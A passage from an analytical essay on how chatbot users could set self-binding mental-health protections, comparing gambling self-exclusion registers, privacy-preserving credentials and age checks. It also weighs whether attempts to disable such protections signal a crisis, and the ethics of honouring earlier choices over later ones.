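A filter on her home broadband would cover her laptop and tablet as well. But encryption hides what she types, so the filter couldn't enforce her topic restriction. It would have to block the whole chatbot for everyone in the house. She could also bypass it by switching her phone to mobile data, so the filter would add little on its own.

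### How gambling registers work

Sweden's gambling self-exclusion register, Spelpaus, applies to new accounts because it is tied to legal identity. Licensed gambling companies check customers against the register using the personal identity number that Swedish residents have, so a new email address makes no difference. Gamblers sign up on the regulator's website, so they don't have to ask a gambling company for help, and they can extend their exclusion at any time.

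The scheme reaches many of the people it is meant for. Håkansson and Åkesson found that at least 60 of 74 patients at their clinic had signed up. People still get around it mainly through unlicensed gambling and by using other people's identities, which, as the table shows, are possible with any register.

GAMSTOP, Britain's online register for people who exclude themselves from gambling, works by comparing personal details. According to its *ONLINE PRIVACY POLICY*, people who join give their name, date of birth, current and past postcodes, email addresses and mobile numbers, and go through an identity check. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, requires gambling businesses to take part and to update their lists of self-excluded customers every 24 hours. It warns that someone whose details change even slightly may still be able to gamble, and asks people to report a new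 surname, address or email.

Expecting people to report new contact details is a lot to ask of someone who may later want to escape the scheme. A person planning to gamble with a new email address can simply leave it out. GAMSTOP tries to address this by collecting more information. Its *BEFORE YOU START* encourages people to give as many details as possible, including old ones. The scheme accepts only UK residents.

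An AI register would be worse for privacy than either of these. It would be a list of people who expect to have a mental health crisis. If chatbot companies sent each new user's details to the register, its operator could see who used which chatbot, including people who had never joined the register. If the operator sent the list to the companies instead, every company would hold details of vulnerable people who might never become its customers.

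A gambling site can also turn away anyone it finds on the register. Ruth still needs an assistant that will talk to her about how she feels, so a register for AI assistants would have to record what kind of protection she wants as well as her name.

### Why scrambling the list is not enough

A common suggestion is to store only hashes of email addresses or phone numbers. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string. The same text always produces the same string, and the calculation is impractical to reverse, so companies could compare strings without exchanging the addresses or numbers.

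However, anyone with the list can run the calculation forwards on guesses and look for matches. If a country's mobile numbers have nine digits that can vary, there are at most a billion of them. A computer that tries ten million a second would hash them all in 100 seconds and recover every number on the list. There are more possible email addresses, but an employer who wanted to check whether Ruth was on the list already has hers and would need only one guess.

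The operator could mix a secret value into each hash. Every company that checks the list on its own would then need the secret, and any of them could leak it. If only the operator knew the secret, the companies would have to send it their users' details, and the operator could again see who used which service.

Hashing also makes near matches impossible, because changing one character produces an unrelated string. The bigger problem is that Ruth can easily get a new address. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) concludes that email addresses and phone numbers are not scarce enough to show that two users are different people. Bank card checks have a similar weakness, because people can use virtual cards.

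### Proving that you are not on the list

In 2001, the cryptographers Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published an efficient system of anonymous credentials. These are digital certificates that let a person prove something about themselves without revealing who they are or letting anyone link one use to another. They rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

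*The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) describes a version close to what Ruth would need. Its proof shows that a person's hidden entry is on one list and missing from another. The design is meant for checking that an identity is valid, but it could work for self-set protections like this:

1. Ruth's phone creates a secret number and a commitment, which is a string that fixes the number without revealing it.
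2. An issuer checks that she is a real person who has not enrolled before, and lets her add one commitment to a public list of valid ones.
3. When she sets a protection, her phone proves that it holds the secret behind her commitment, and the operator copies the commitment to a block list.
4. Whenever anyone opens an account with a participating chatbot, the company asks for a proof that the person's commitment is on the valid list and not on the block list.
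5. The company checks the proof. It never sees the commitment, so it can't tell who the person is or whether they have used another service.

On her bad night, Ruth's phone can't produce the proof, and the new account starts with cautious settings. But if the issuer remembers which commitment is hers, it can look her up on the block list. A blind signature prevents this, and Friedman and Resnick explain it using an envelope and carbon paper. Ruth seals her commitment in the envelope with the carbon paper and signs the outside. The issuer checks her signature and signs the outside too, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the commitment inside. She then has a signed commitment that the issuer has never seen, and can add it to the public list herself. She should wait a while first, because the issuer could otherwise guess that the newest entry belongs to its latest visitor.

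Simpler lists of cancelled credentials reveal more. *CRSet* (2025) describes a standard that assigns each credential a digit in a public string of zeros and ones, which the issuer changes from zero to one to cancel the credential. If a register worked this way, anyone watching the string could see each time someone switched on a protection. AnonCreds, an existing credential system, already uses zero-knowledge proofs to check anonymously whether a credential has been cancelled.

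Even if the proof itself reveals nothing else, a chatbot can learn something when a person can't prove that they aren't on the block list. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 1,000 are on the list. If 5% of the others have no credential or don't want to use it, 50,950 people won't provide a proof, and only about 2% of them are on the list. The chatbot then learns very little about Ruth from her missing proof. But if only 0.1% of the others lack a credential, about half of the people without a proof are on the list. So as more people use the system, a missing proof becomes stronger evidence that Ruth is on the list. Allowing people to decline the check and accept the cautious settings would help to hide her.

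### Tokens that a site can check by itself

Privacy Pass, an internet standard that Cloudflare and Apple already use, may be easier to build on. It lets people prove to a website that they are not bots by showing a token instead of solving a puzzle. An issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, and the website checks the signature without contacting the issuer.

With one common kind of token, Ruth's phone gets the issuer's signature on a random number *m* without revealing *m* to the issuer. The phone picks another random number *r* and sends the issuer *m* × *r*ᵉ, where *e* is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer raises this to its secret power *d*. The keys are chosen so that (*r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *r* in the arithmetic they use, so the result is *m*ᵈ × *r*. The phone divides by *r*, which leaves *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on *m*.

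*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes issuing such tokens to people who hold the European Union's new digital identity wallet, so that websites can tell that a person is behind each visit. For these tokens to carry Ruth's protection, the issuer would also have to check the block list and refuse her a token if she was on it. The issuer would then know that she had set a protection, but it still couldn't see which websites she visited.

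Tokens also remain valid after the check. If Ruth collected some on Sunday and set her protection on Monday, she could use Sunday's tokens until the issuer changed its key. Changing the key every day would prevent this, but her phone would have to fetch new tokens daily. Porcelli points out that an issuer and a site that share records may be able to guess who someone is if they visit the site soon after fetching a token. Ruth sets her protections weeks before she needs them, so changing the key once a week is probably often enough.

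### One person, one secret

A company could hold Ruth to her restriction without any list of vulnerable people if it could tell that two accounts belonged to the same person. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a real person and nothing more. An issuer gives each person at most one. When the holder signs up to a service, their device combines the secret in the credential with the service's name:

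*n* = H(secret, service)

H is a hash function, and *n* is called a nullifier. The secret is a very long random number, so it can't be guessed the way a phone number can. Ruth's phone would produce the same *n* each time she signed up to the same chatbot, so the company could store her restriction next to *n* and apply it to every account she opened there. At another company she would have a different *n*, and the two companies couldn't tell that both values belonged to her.

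That privacy also limits the restriction to one company. If Ruth's phone used "all AI services" in place of the company's name, she would have the same *n* everywhere and her restriction would follow her, but the companies could combine their records on her. Friedman and Resnick describe the same choice for online auctions, where one identifier might cover a single kind of auction, a whole site or every auction on the internet. The proof against a shared block list avoids this trade-off, but it again requires a list.

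Personhood credentials are meant to stop one person from running thousands of accounts, so a few spare identities do little damage to that goal. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, partly so that nobody has to depend on one they distrust, and accept that a person might then hold three credentials instead of one. But Ruth could get around her protection with a single spare, by setting the protection using one credential and opening a new account with another.

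The EU wallet has a similar gap. According to Porcelli, current plans require the wallet to let people hold several pseudonyms at one service and delete them, so someone who has used up the tokens allowed to one pseudonym can create another. The current design does not support pseudonyms that limit each person to a fixed number of identities, though this is a requirement for the future.

### Who would issue the credential?

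The issuer has to be able to tell whether someone has enrolled before, which not every website can do. Adler and colleagues suggest checking identity documents, scanning biometrics, or having people vouch for one another. Vouching is the weakest for Ruth's purpose, because someone with separate circles of friends may be able to get a credential through each.

Identity documents seem the most practical basis for giving each person a single credential. The issuer could be a government or an independent body that checks government documents. If several issuers rely on the same identity card, they could check privately with one another whether someone had already used it, which would stop that person from getting a second credential with the same card. But about 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document.

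Ideally, the issuer would have nothing to do with mental health. If people got the same credential to book concert tickets or join a forum, having one would reveal nothing about their health. The issuer should also be separate from the chatbot companies, because a company that issued the credentials itself would have an incentive to let customers back in.

Adler and colleagues write that an issuer that keeps no link between people and their credentials protects their privacy, but can't tell which credential to cancel when someone loses theirs. If Ruth reported her phone lost and got a new credential, she would no longer be on the block list. The issuer could make her wait a few days for the replacement, though this would be hard on people who really had lost their phones. Or it could set credentials to expire often and have Ruth renew her protection at the same time.

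Someone could also lend Ruth a credential. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya discouraged this by designing their system so that lending one credential meant lending all of them. A friend might let Ruth use a chatbot account but be much less willing to give her everything they use to prove who they are. The design would do little to stop a friend from signing up on Ruth's behalf.

### Age checks that could carry a signal

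Such a system is most likely to reach chatbots through age checks. As Porcelli describes it, the EU's age-verification app gets a batch of digital statements from a dedicated provider, each confirming that the user is over a certain age. The user shows one to a website, which checks that the provider is on a list of trusted providers. The website doesn't have to register with the authorities. The preferred version uses a zero-knowledge proof. In April 2026, the European Commission urged member states to make the app available by the end of the year.

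The app covers only age, but a similar statement could confirm that someone was not under a self-set protection. Unlike an adult who wants to prove their age to get into a site, Ruth would want to hide her protection, so she would leave out any statement that she had one. Sites would instead have to require a statement that a user has no protection, and everyone without one would have to provide it.

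California's AB 1043, enacted in October 2025, requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account on a device, and to give apps an age bracket instead of a birth date. The requirement takes effect in January 2027. As enacted, the law relies on the age entered by the person setting up the account and doesn't require an identity document. It doesn't cover self-set protections, but the same channel could carry the signal described earlier, so an app that checks a user's age bracket could also check whether the user wants cautious answers.

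Not all age checks would be suitable. In US states that require them, a single provider serves more than 60% of the websites that check ages, according to research cited by Porcelli. The provider often asks for a face photo, a government identity document and the site the person wants to visit. If it also held a record of self-set protections, one company would have a person's face, their browsing and a clue to their mental health.

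### What stays out of reach

A check on new accounts can't reach a model that runs on Ruth's own computer, because she doesn't need an account and no company is there to ask her for a proof. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that people could already run some openly released models on ordinary hardware through desktop apps. The phone or computer could block new apps from being installed, which would help if somebody else held the passcode. Setting up a model for the first time may also take long enough to make some people stop, but once it is installed, they can open it as easily as any other app.

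Ruth could get around a device setting by borrowing a laptop, and around the other protections by using a friend's account that is already logged in. She could also go to a service that doesn't take part, perhaps in another country. Sweden can at least require its licensed casinos to use one register, whereas a voluntary scheme for chatbots would probably attract the more careful companies first.

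That could make matters worse. Suppose Ruth would otherwise have moved from her own assistant to another careful one, and the register now turns her away there. If she gives up for the night, this averts 8 units of harm, the part of the earlier benefit of 10 that she would have lost by moving. If she goes on to a careless service instead, it adds 15. When a share *p* of the people turned away go on to a careless service, the register helps only if:

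8(1 − *p*) > 15*p*

So *p* must be below 8/23, or about 35%. Nobody knows the real share, and the harm figures are invented. But participating companies can keep *p* down by giving people like Ruth a cautious assistant instead of refusing them an account.

### Checking everyone for the sake of a few

In the hypothetical year used earlier to compare breach rates, 1,000 people with a topic restriction tried 40 times during crises to reach the barred subject through a new account. If one user in a thousand sets such a restriction, a company would have to check a million users to catch those 40 attempts, or 25,000 users per attempt. If 2% of users can't get a credential, the company would also turn away 20,000 people or put them on cautious settings, which is 500 people per attempt.

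Taking a few seconds of each user's time may be reasonable if it prevents serious harm. Shutting out people without identity documents is harder to justify, especially as some of them will be looking for help. Protecting people like Ruth, who asked for a safeguard, is therefore not enough reason to make everyone prove who they are, even anonymously. A signal from her own phone works in fewer places, but it restricts only people who asked for it and anyone who borrows their phones.

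If a company already checks everyone's age, a second question takes its users very little extra time. The danger is that an employer or insurer could also ask Ruth to prove that she isn't on the block list. The cryptography would make her answer more reliable, but it wouldn't stop them from asking. A law that allowed such proofs would have to forbid anyone to demand them for a job, insurance or housing. The ban would be easier to enforce if everyone who asked for a proof had to register first, as companies must before requesting identity data from the EU wallet. Websites that check only age statements are exempt from registration, so a protection signal would need a stricter rule than the age system it was added to.

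## Is an attempt to switch off a protection a warning sign?

An attempt to switch off a protection is probably a weak warning sign in the average user and a stronger one in someone who often has crises. It is reason enough to ask how the person is, and perhaps to tell their supporter if the person agreed to that in advance. On its own, it doesn't justify sending the police or an ambulance.

### Why it could be a sign

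Ruth might type something bleak because she is tired or quoting a song, but to cancel the alert to her sister, she has to find the right page and confirm the change. She has little reason to visit that page on an ordinary day, so a change there stands out more than a sad message would.

The attempt also relates to a risk Ruth identified herself. If she cancels the alert in June because she is becoming manic, she is doing something she could have predicted in spring. Since her messages are cheerful, the cancelled alert may be the only sign of the episode the provider gets.

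### Why it often won't be

Ruth might cancel the same alert after two good years because it reminds her of being ill. She might be tired of a topic restriction that keeps refusing harmless questions. She might have quarrelled with her sister, or want to spare her because her sister has troubles of her own. In ChatGPT, she would have to remove her sister as a contact just to correct a phone number. Other people need to get away from a controlling supporter.

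Being unwell can also make a person less likely to try to switch off a protection. Changing settings takes some energy, and a person in a deep depression may leave them as they are. If people mostly remove protections because they have recovered, an attempt to remove one would suggest that the person is less likely to be in crisis.

### Working out the chances

How worrying an attempt is depends on how common crises are and how strongly they are linked to attempts. Let *p* be the share of people who are in crisis in a given week, and let *k* be how many times likelier a person in crisis is to make an attempt that week than a person who isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who makes an attempt is in crisis is:

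*pk* ÷ (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, or 1,500 people per million users. This figure is a starting point for *p*.

Suppose 2% of those 1,500 people try to switch off a protection that week, and 0.1% of everyone else does, so *k* is 20. About 30 people in crisis and 999 others would then make an attempt, so the chance that a person who makes one is in crisis would be about 3%.

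This calculation assumes that every user has a protection to switch off. People who set one up probably have more crises than the average user, so suppose that 5% of them are in crisis in a given week. Out of 100,000 such people, the 5,000 in crisis would make 100 attempts to switch off the protection, and the other 95,000 would make 95. About 51% of the attempts would then come from people in crisis.

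Both the 20 and the 5% are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them:

| How much likelier an attempt is in a crisis (*k*) | 0.15% in crisis | 1% in crisis | 5% in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Twice as likely | 0.3% | 2% | 10% |
| 5 times | 0.7% | 5% | 21% |
| 20 times | 3% | 17% | 51% |

The 0.15% is an estimate too, and OpenAI warned that it might change materially as its methods improved. It covers only people who said something explicit and leaves out mania. OpenAI separately estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people are in both groups, but even adding the two figures in full would raise the 3% only to about 4%.

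The share of enrolled users who are in crisis also depends on how a company recruits them. In September, an NPR producer opened a new ChatGPT account and saw no mention of Trusted Contact during sign-up (NPR, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature when a user who is typing seems to have suicidal thoughts and significant distress. If most people enrol that way, the share in crisis could be high. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention expert, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. That would probably protect more people, but each removal would be weaker evidence of a crisis because a larger share of enrolled users would be well.

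Most people in crisis may never try to switch off a protection, so watching for attempts is also a poor way to find them. In the example with 100,000 people, 4,900 of the 5,000 in crisis leave their settings alone. If Ruth's sister hears nothing that week, the chance that Ruth is in crisis falls only from 5% to 4.9%.

### Replacing the assumptions with data

A provider could replace the 5% by surveying a random sample of people who have a protection. To replace the 20, researchers would need to compare how often people try to switch off a protection in weeks when they report a crisis with how often they try in other weeks. Short phone surveys combined with the settings history could supply both numbers.

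Researchers could also directly estimate how likely it is that someone who tries to switch off a protection is in crisis, by asking a random sample of people who had just tried how they were that week. If half of 200 people said they had been in crisis, the true share would probably be between 43% and 57%. But the people who were most unwell might not reply, and someone in a manic episode might report feeling wonderful. Asking again a few months later would catch some of those mistakes.

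The earlier comparison of breach rates used an invented year in which most attempts to switch off a protection came during a crisis, so it is not evidence about real attempts.

### What gambling can and can't show

The nearest comparison from gambling is far below 20. In the Swedish survey by Håkansson and Komzia, self-excluders with gambling problems were about 2.2 times as likely as other self-excluders to have breached their exclusion. If *k* were also 2.2 for AI protections, an attempt would raise the estimated chance that someone is in crisis from 5% to about 10%. However, gambling during an exclusion differs from asking to end it, and a long-standing gambling problem differs from a crisis.

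*Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling*, a study of customers of the betting company Unibet, suggests that even signing up for self-exclusion is a poor indicator of problem gambling. People sign up for many reasons, and their reasons for wanting to end the exclusion may be just as varied.

Malta's gambling regulator treats a request to end a self-exclusion early as something to look into. According to the Malta Gaming Authority's *When is the player allowed to decrease or revoke a self-exclusion?*, players must explain in writing why they were excluded and what has changed since. The gambling company may accept or refuse the request. If it agrees to end a fixed-term exclusion, the account stays closed for at least another 24 hours. These rules are a precaution and don't show that the people who ask are in danger.

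None of this evidence shows that revoking a self-exclusion predicts a crisis. It is also unclear whether anyone has tested this for people who raise their gambling limits or withdraw from a safety plan.

### What people at risk want to happen

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Of these, 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts in that year, and 71.3% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both.

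The researchers asked them to imagine someone telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts that they partly wanted to act on, and to rank six replies by how appropriate they were. Three replies directed the person to crisis resources or immediately connected them to a human. In the other three, the chatbot asked questions or kept talking, and offered help along the way or only if it became necessary.

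From these rankings, the researchers gave each person a score. Someone who ranked all three resource-or-human replies at the top scored +3, someone who ranked them all at the bottom scored −3, and zero meant no overall preference. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among people with such thoughts, and +0.07 among people with two or more risk markers.

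Preference for escalation fell as clinical risk rose, but only to about zero, so on average the people at highest risk did not reject escalation. The score also combines very different replies. Someone who has seen the same hotline number many times might rank it low and still want to talk to a human. Across the whole sample, 21.8% ranked an immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% ranked it last.

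A provider could take these results as a reason to consult people earlier. If those closest to danger want something different from everyone else, a company shouldn't design its response around what healthy users find reassuring. Asking in advance could also reveal obstacles that somebody can remove. One participant feared that nobody could look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's, if they had to go into hospital. In a calm week, they might be able to arrange care for him.

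Another provider might conclude that it shouldn't escalate at all, since the people who know crises best are the least keen on it. A clinician could reply that wanting to be left alone may be part of the illness. The survey can't settle this, because participants may have been well or unwell when they answered, and 43.1% had been in serious distress in the month before. They also judged which reply was appropriate for someone else in an imagined case, so they might choose differently for themselves.

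Consulting people earlier seems better than a rule against escalation, which would fail those who want a human straight away. An average near zero can result from strong preferences in opposite directions. Participants also rated it important that a chatbot notice when they are in crisis (4.16 out of 5 on average), so many would probably not want it to ignore the signs. The survey had no question about alerting someone the user had chosen, whom some people might prefer to a stranger.

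### Matching the response to the evidence

The weaker the evidence, the less harm a response should do if it is mistaken. If a response does *B* units of good for someone in crisis and *H* units of harm to someone who is well, it is worth making when the chance of crisis is above *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*). For a question that does 50 times as much good as harm, the threshold is 2%, so it would be worth asking even at the 3% calculated for all users. For a message to a supporter that does as much harm as good, the threshold is 50%. A 51% chance would barely exceed that, and a slightly lower guess for either assumption would reverse the decision.

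| Response | What would justify it | Harm if the person is well |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how they are | Any disabling attempt | A moment's irritation |
| Offer support | Any disabling attempt | They may feel patronised |
| Delay the change | Their earlier agreement to a delay | An unwanted restriction lasts a little longer |
| Tell the supporter | Their earlier agreement to this notice | Worry, a quarrel or some loss of privacy |
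| Have staff review conversations | A separate sign of serious danger, and clear notice that staff may read them | A stranger reads private messages |
| Call emergency services | Strong evidence of immediate danger | A frightening visit and lasting distrust |

The question should be brief, and Ruth should be able to skip it. Malta's rule lets a gambling company turn down a player whose reasons it doesn't accept, but the assistant shouldn't judge Ruth's answer, because she would soon learn which one to give.

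The survey gives some support for suggesting that people contact a friend or relative. Participants whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of reporting that they had contacted someone they trusted. Suggesting professional or crisis support had no clear association with contacting a professional. This doesn't prove that the suggestions led people to make contact, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has mentioned one. The assistant should still show crisis lines, because some people have nobody to ring.

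Delaying a change and telling a supporter are easier to justify if Ruth chose both measures when she set up the protection. Her sister would then hear about the removal because Ruth had asked for that, and the provider wouldn't need to decide whether Ruth was in crisis. Telling her sister would be much more intrusive if the provider introduced the measure later without asking Ruth.

When a user changes a setting, staff have nothing to review unless they open the user's conversations. They shouldn't do so because of a disabling attempt alone, since users would then lose privacy by cancelling an alert. Human judgment also varies. Clinicians who rated the chatbot's replies for OpenAI's 2025 work agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging replies rather than how much danger a user was in, but agreeing on the danger may be just as hard.

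Calling emergency services requires much stronger evidence, because a visit can harm people whether or not they are in crisis. Varadarajan and colleagues note that fear of involuntary hospital admission and police encounters may keep people away from professional care. Even if the chance of crisis really were 51%, the attempt wouldn't show whether Ruth was in immediate danger. Her own words or a call with her sister might show that.

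### Notices of removal and systems that read chats

A provider doesn't need anyone to read Ruth's conversations to tell her sister that the alerts have ended. It only has to record the settings change, which it must do anyway to stop the alerts. It can be certain that they have ended, even if it doesn't know why.

Software that scans conversations has to work out from Ruth's words whether she is in danger. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI also calls recognising risk that emerges over time a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signs can be subtle or scattered across many messages. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that alerts based on conversations failed in practice, though on teenagers'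 accounts rather than in a protection that adults set for themselves.

Even so, scanning could find far more crises than removal notices do. Suppose software detects 80% of crises and wrongly flags 1% of people who are well. Among the 100,000 people in the earlier example, it would find 4,000 of the 5,000 crises and raise 950 false alarms. Removal notices would find 100 and raise 95 false alarms. But the software would have to process private messages from all 100,000 people. If a company scanned every user's conversations instead, and 0.15% of users were in crisis, only about 11% of the flags would be correct.

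Removal notices are more useful for Ruth in June, when her messages contain nothing alarming, while scanning is more useful for someone in despair who never thinks about the settings. Neither method will help if the person moves to another company's app.

The person who receives a removal notice may also know much more than the provider does. Suppose Ruth's sister thinks there is a 30% chance that Ruth is in crisis because she sounded strange on the phone. If an attempt is 20 times more likely in a crisis, the notice should raise that to about 90%. If they had a long, ordinary lunch that day and her sister puts the chance at 1%, the notice should raise it only to about 17%.

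So the notice should state only what has happened. The provider could tell Ruth's sister that Ruth has removed the alert, that people do this for many reasons, and that it might be a good time to say hello. That would give her sister a reason to call. If the provider instead told her that Ruth may be in crisis, it would be presenting a guess as fact, and could start a quarrel if the guess was wrong.

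The provider could also make the notices more informative by letting Ruth edit a phone number without removing her sister. If 45 of the 95 attempts by people who were well were only corrections of this kind, no longer counting them would leave 100 attempts by people in crisis and 50 by people who were well. The chance that an attempt came from someone in crisis would rise from 51% to 67%, without anyone collecting more information about Ruth.

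### When leaving has a price

If switching off a protection leads to questions, delays and a worried phone call, some people won't enrol. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% said they had used AI for emotional support partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. They weren't asked about alerts, but someone with that fear has a reason to avoid a setting that involves other people and is awkward to cancel.

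Notifying supporters when someone removes an alert can do more harm than good if it deters even a small share of people from enrolling. Suppose the alert averts 10 units of harm for every 100 people who have it, and the notice averts one more. The notice then does net harm if it deters more than one in eleven (about 9%) of the people who would otherwise have enrolled. The limit is lower if the people it deters are at higher risk than the rest.

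If trying to switch off a protection has consequences, people who have already enrolled can also learn to get around it quietly. If Ruth learns that removing her sister leads to a phone call, she might leave the alert on and open a second account. Suppose half of the people in crisis who would have removed an alert do this. Attempts by people in crisis fall from 100 to 50, while the 95 attempts by people not in crisis continue, so the chance that an attempt comes from someone in crisis drops from 51% to 34%. The alert still seems to be working to 50 supporters, but it will never pick up what the person types in the second account.

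Others may stop confiding in a chatbot at all. That could be good if they talk to someone else instead, but 16.3% of participants in the survey said AI was the only mental health support they used. About 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. They may have nobody else to tell if the response to an attempt to switch off a protection drives them away.

The provider can limit the drawbacks by explaining, before Ruth enrols, what will happen if she leaves. Participants rated transparency about the limits of privacy at 4.34 out of 5, higher than they rated emotional warmth. The provider could also let her pause a protection for a few days, after the usual delay, so that irritation doesn't lead her to remove it for good. She should also be able to choose the alert without the removal notice. Ruth may want her sister to be told if she cancels the alert, but someone who would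 refuse it on those terms is better off with an alert they can cancel privately than with none.

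## When may an earlier choice overrule a later one made in distress?

An earlier choice may overrule a later one for a limited time if the person made it for this kind of crisis, the warning signs they described have appeared, and help stays available. It should not overrule the later choice of someone who understands what they are asking for and whose circumstances have changed in a way they didn't foresee. Telling these two situations apart is hard, and the company that runs the chatbot is in a poor position to do it.

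### Two requests

During her first manic episode, Ruth borrowed money for a shop that never opened. So in spring she added a second restriction, telling her assistant not to help with loans, leases or large purchases. In June, she is sleeping four hours a night and has found premises she thinks are perfect. She asks the assistant to lift the restriction. She can recite the terms of the lease and list the usual reasons why shops fail.

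Daniel, another invented user, barred his AI from discussing death two years ago, after a depression in which he thought about it night after night. His father died last week. Daniel is sad and sleeps badly, but he is eating, seeing friends and thinking clearly. He wants to talk about how his father died and what to say at the funeral.

### For the earlier choice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of earlier choices in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal or a football match, from critical interests, which concern whether a life goes well as a whole. These include raising one's children well and keeping faith with one's convictions. Dworkin argued that competent people may protect their critical interests by deciding how others should treat them if they lose competence. He called this precedent autonomy.

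Dworkin's central example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. Suppose that Margo, while well, had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. Dworkin would honour it, even though she now enjoys her days. In his view, her earlier decision still stands because she has not made a new one while capable of autonomy.

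That reasoning also allows a competent change of mind to cancel the earlier choice. Daniel is competent, so his request overrides what he chose earlier. If mania has taken away Ruth's competence, the restriction stands and protects her home and her sister's trust from a few weeks of excitement. But if she is only becoming manic and is still competent, Dworkin's principle would let her sign the lease.

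A restriction would do the most good in early mania. Similarly, *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that people in psychiatry usually mean Ulysses contracts to apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent.

In *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* (2019), Harriet Standing and Rob Lawlor tried to close this gap by arguing that competence comes in degrees. On a scale from 0 to 100 where the law treats anyone above 50 as competent, Ruth might be at 90 in spring and 60 in June. If only the threshold matters, both decisions are valid and the later one prevails. Standing and Lawlor would give the spring decision more weight because she was better able to make it. They also argue that these contracts protect what matters most to people and restrict them only temporarily. They limit the argument to people with severe recurrent illness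 who have relapsed before, so Ruth would be relying on her own experience of mania.

Tiredness and alcohol lower competence too, yet few people think a decision made at breakfast should always overrule one made after dinner. Daniel's case is a harder problem for the argument. Grief may have brought him down from 90 to 80, but it would be absurd to hold him to his old rule for that reason. He wrote the rule before he knew his father was dead, and a person's earlier judgement, even if it was better, counts for little on a question they hadn't considered.

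### For the later choice

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser answered Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argued that Margo can no longer remember or care about the values behind her document, but can still enjoy her life, which withholding treatment would end. Dresser doubted that people can know in advance what living with dementia will be like, or that everyone cares as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their life a coherent shape. She thought doctors should look at the patient's current interests.

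For Daniel, this leads to the same answer as Dworkin's view. It also gives Ruth only a weak case for lifting her restriction. Margo will never again be the woman who signed the document, whereas Ruth will probably recover within weeks or months and have to repay the loan. Her interests in June therefore include her interests in September. A few days without help on a lease will frustrate her, but she won't lose anything she can't get back. Dresser's objection would be much stronger if the restriction left Ruth frightened and with nobody to talk to.

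A more radical doubt is whether Ruth in spring and Ruth in June are the same person in the sense that matters. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, which comes in degrees. He imagined a young Russian who will inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, the young man signs a document that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and to regard the man who then seeks her consent as somebody else.

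This is a supporter-held unlock, and it bears on Schelling's point that whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it. If the older man is in effect someone else, he can't release his wife from a promise she made to the younger one. But then it is also unclear why the younger man may decide what happens to the older man's land.

Likewise, if mania makes Ruth a different person, her spring self loses the special authority people have over their own lives. But then the manic Ruth has no right to run up debts that someone else will have to pay, so there would still be a reason to keep the restriction, to protect that other person. The doubt that she is the same person also seems overstated, since she keeps her memories during mania and usually returns to her old plans after it. Parfit's view matters more for rules that have stood for years. Daniel is less closely connected now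 to the man who wrote his restriction than he was a week after writing it, which is a reason for restrictions to expire unless people renew them.

So Dworkin and Dresser agree about Daniel, and largely agree about Ruth once she is severely manic. The early stage, when she is unwell but still competent, remains in dispute.

### What capacity is, and who judges it

Mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, people lack it if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The Act presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise decision does not prove that they lack it. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, describe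 capacity as the ability to decide on the basis of one's own fundamental values and preferences.

Ruth can understand and remember the lease, but she may be unable to weigh it if the thought of failing no longer seems real to her. An assessor would have to ask how she reached her decision and compare that with how she normally thinks. Capacity depends partly on how complex the decision is, so she might lack the capacity to sign a ten-year lease and still be able to decide what to have for dinner.

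Experts also disagree about people whose capacity comes and goes. *Neuroethics and treatment without consent* describes lawyers who accept a competent decision made in a brief lucid period, and psychiatrists who regard it as the product of an unstable mind. According to the same paper, some legal decision-makers now give weight to a person's wishes, whether or not the person has capacity, if the wishes are fairly stable, fit the person's preferences when well and carry no serious consequences. A provider could test the first condition by asking Ruth to confirm her request the next afternoon, without anyone having to assess her capacity.

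A provider that tried to assess capacity would have only Ruth's words to go on. It can't tell that she is talking too fast or hasn't eaten, and it can't ask her sister what she is usually like. Software that looks for distress might flag Daniel even though he is competent, and miss Ruth because she is delighted. The provider also has a commercial interest in the answer, and anyone it judged incompetent would have no court to appeal to.

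### How psychiatry binds people in advance

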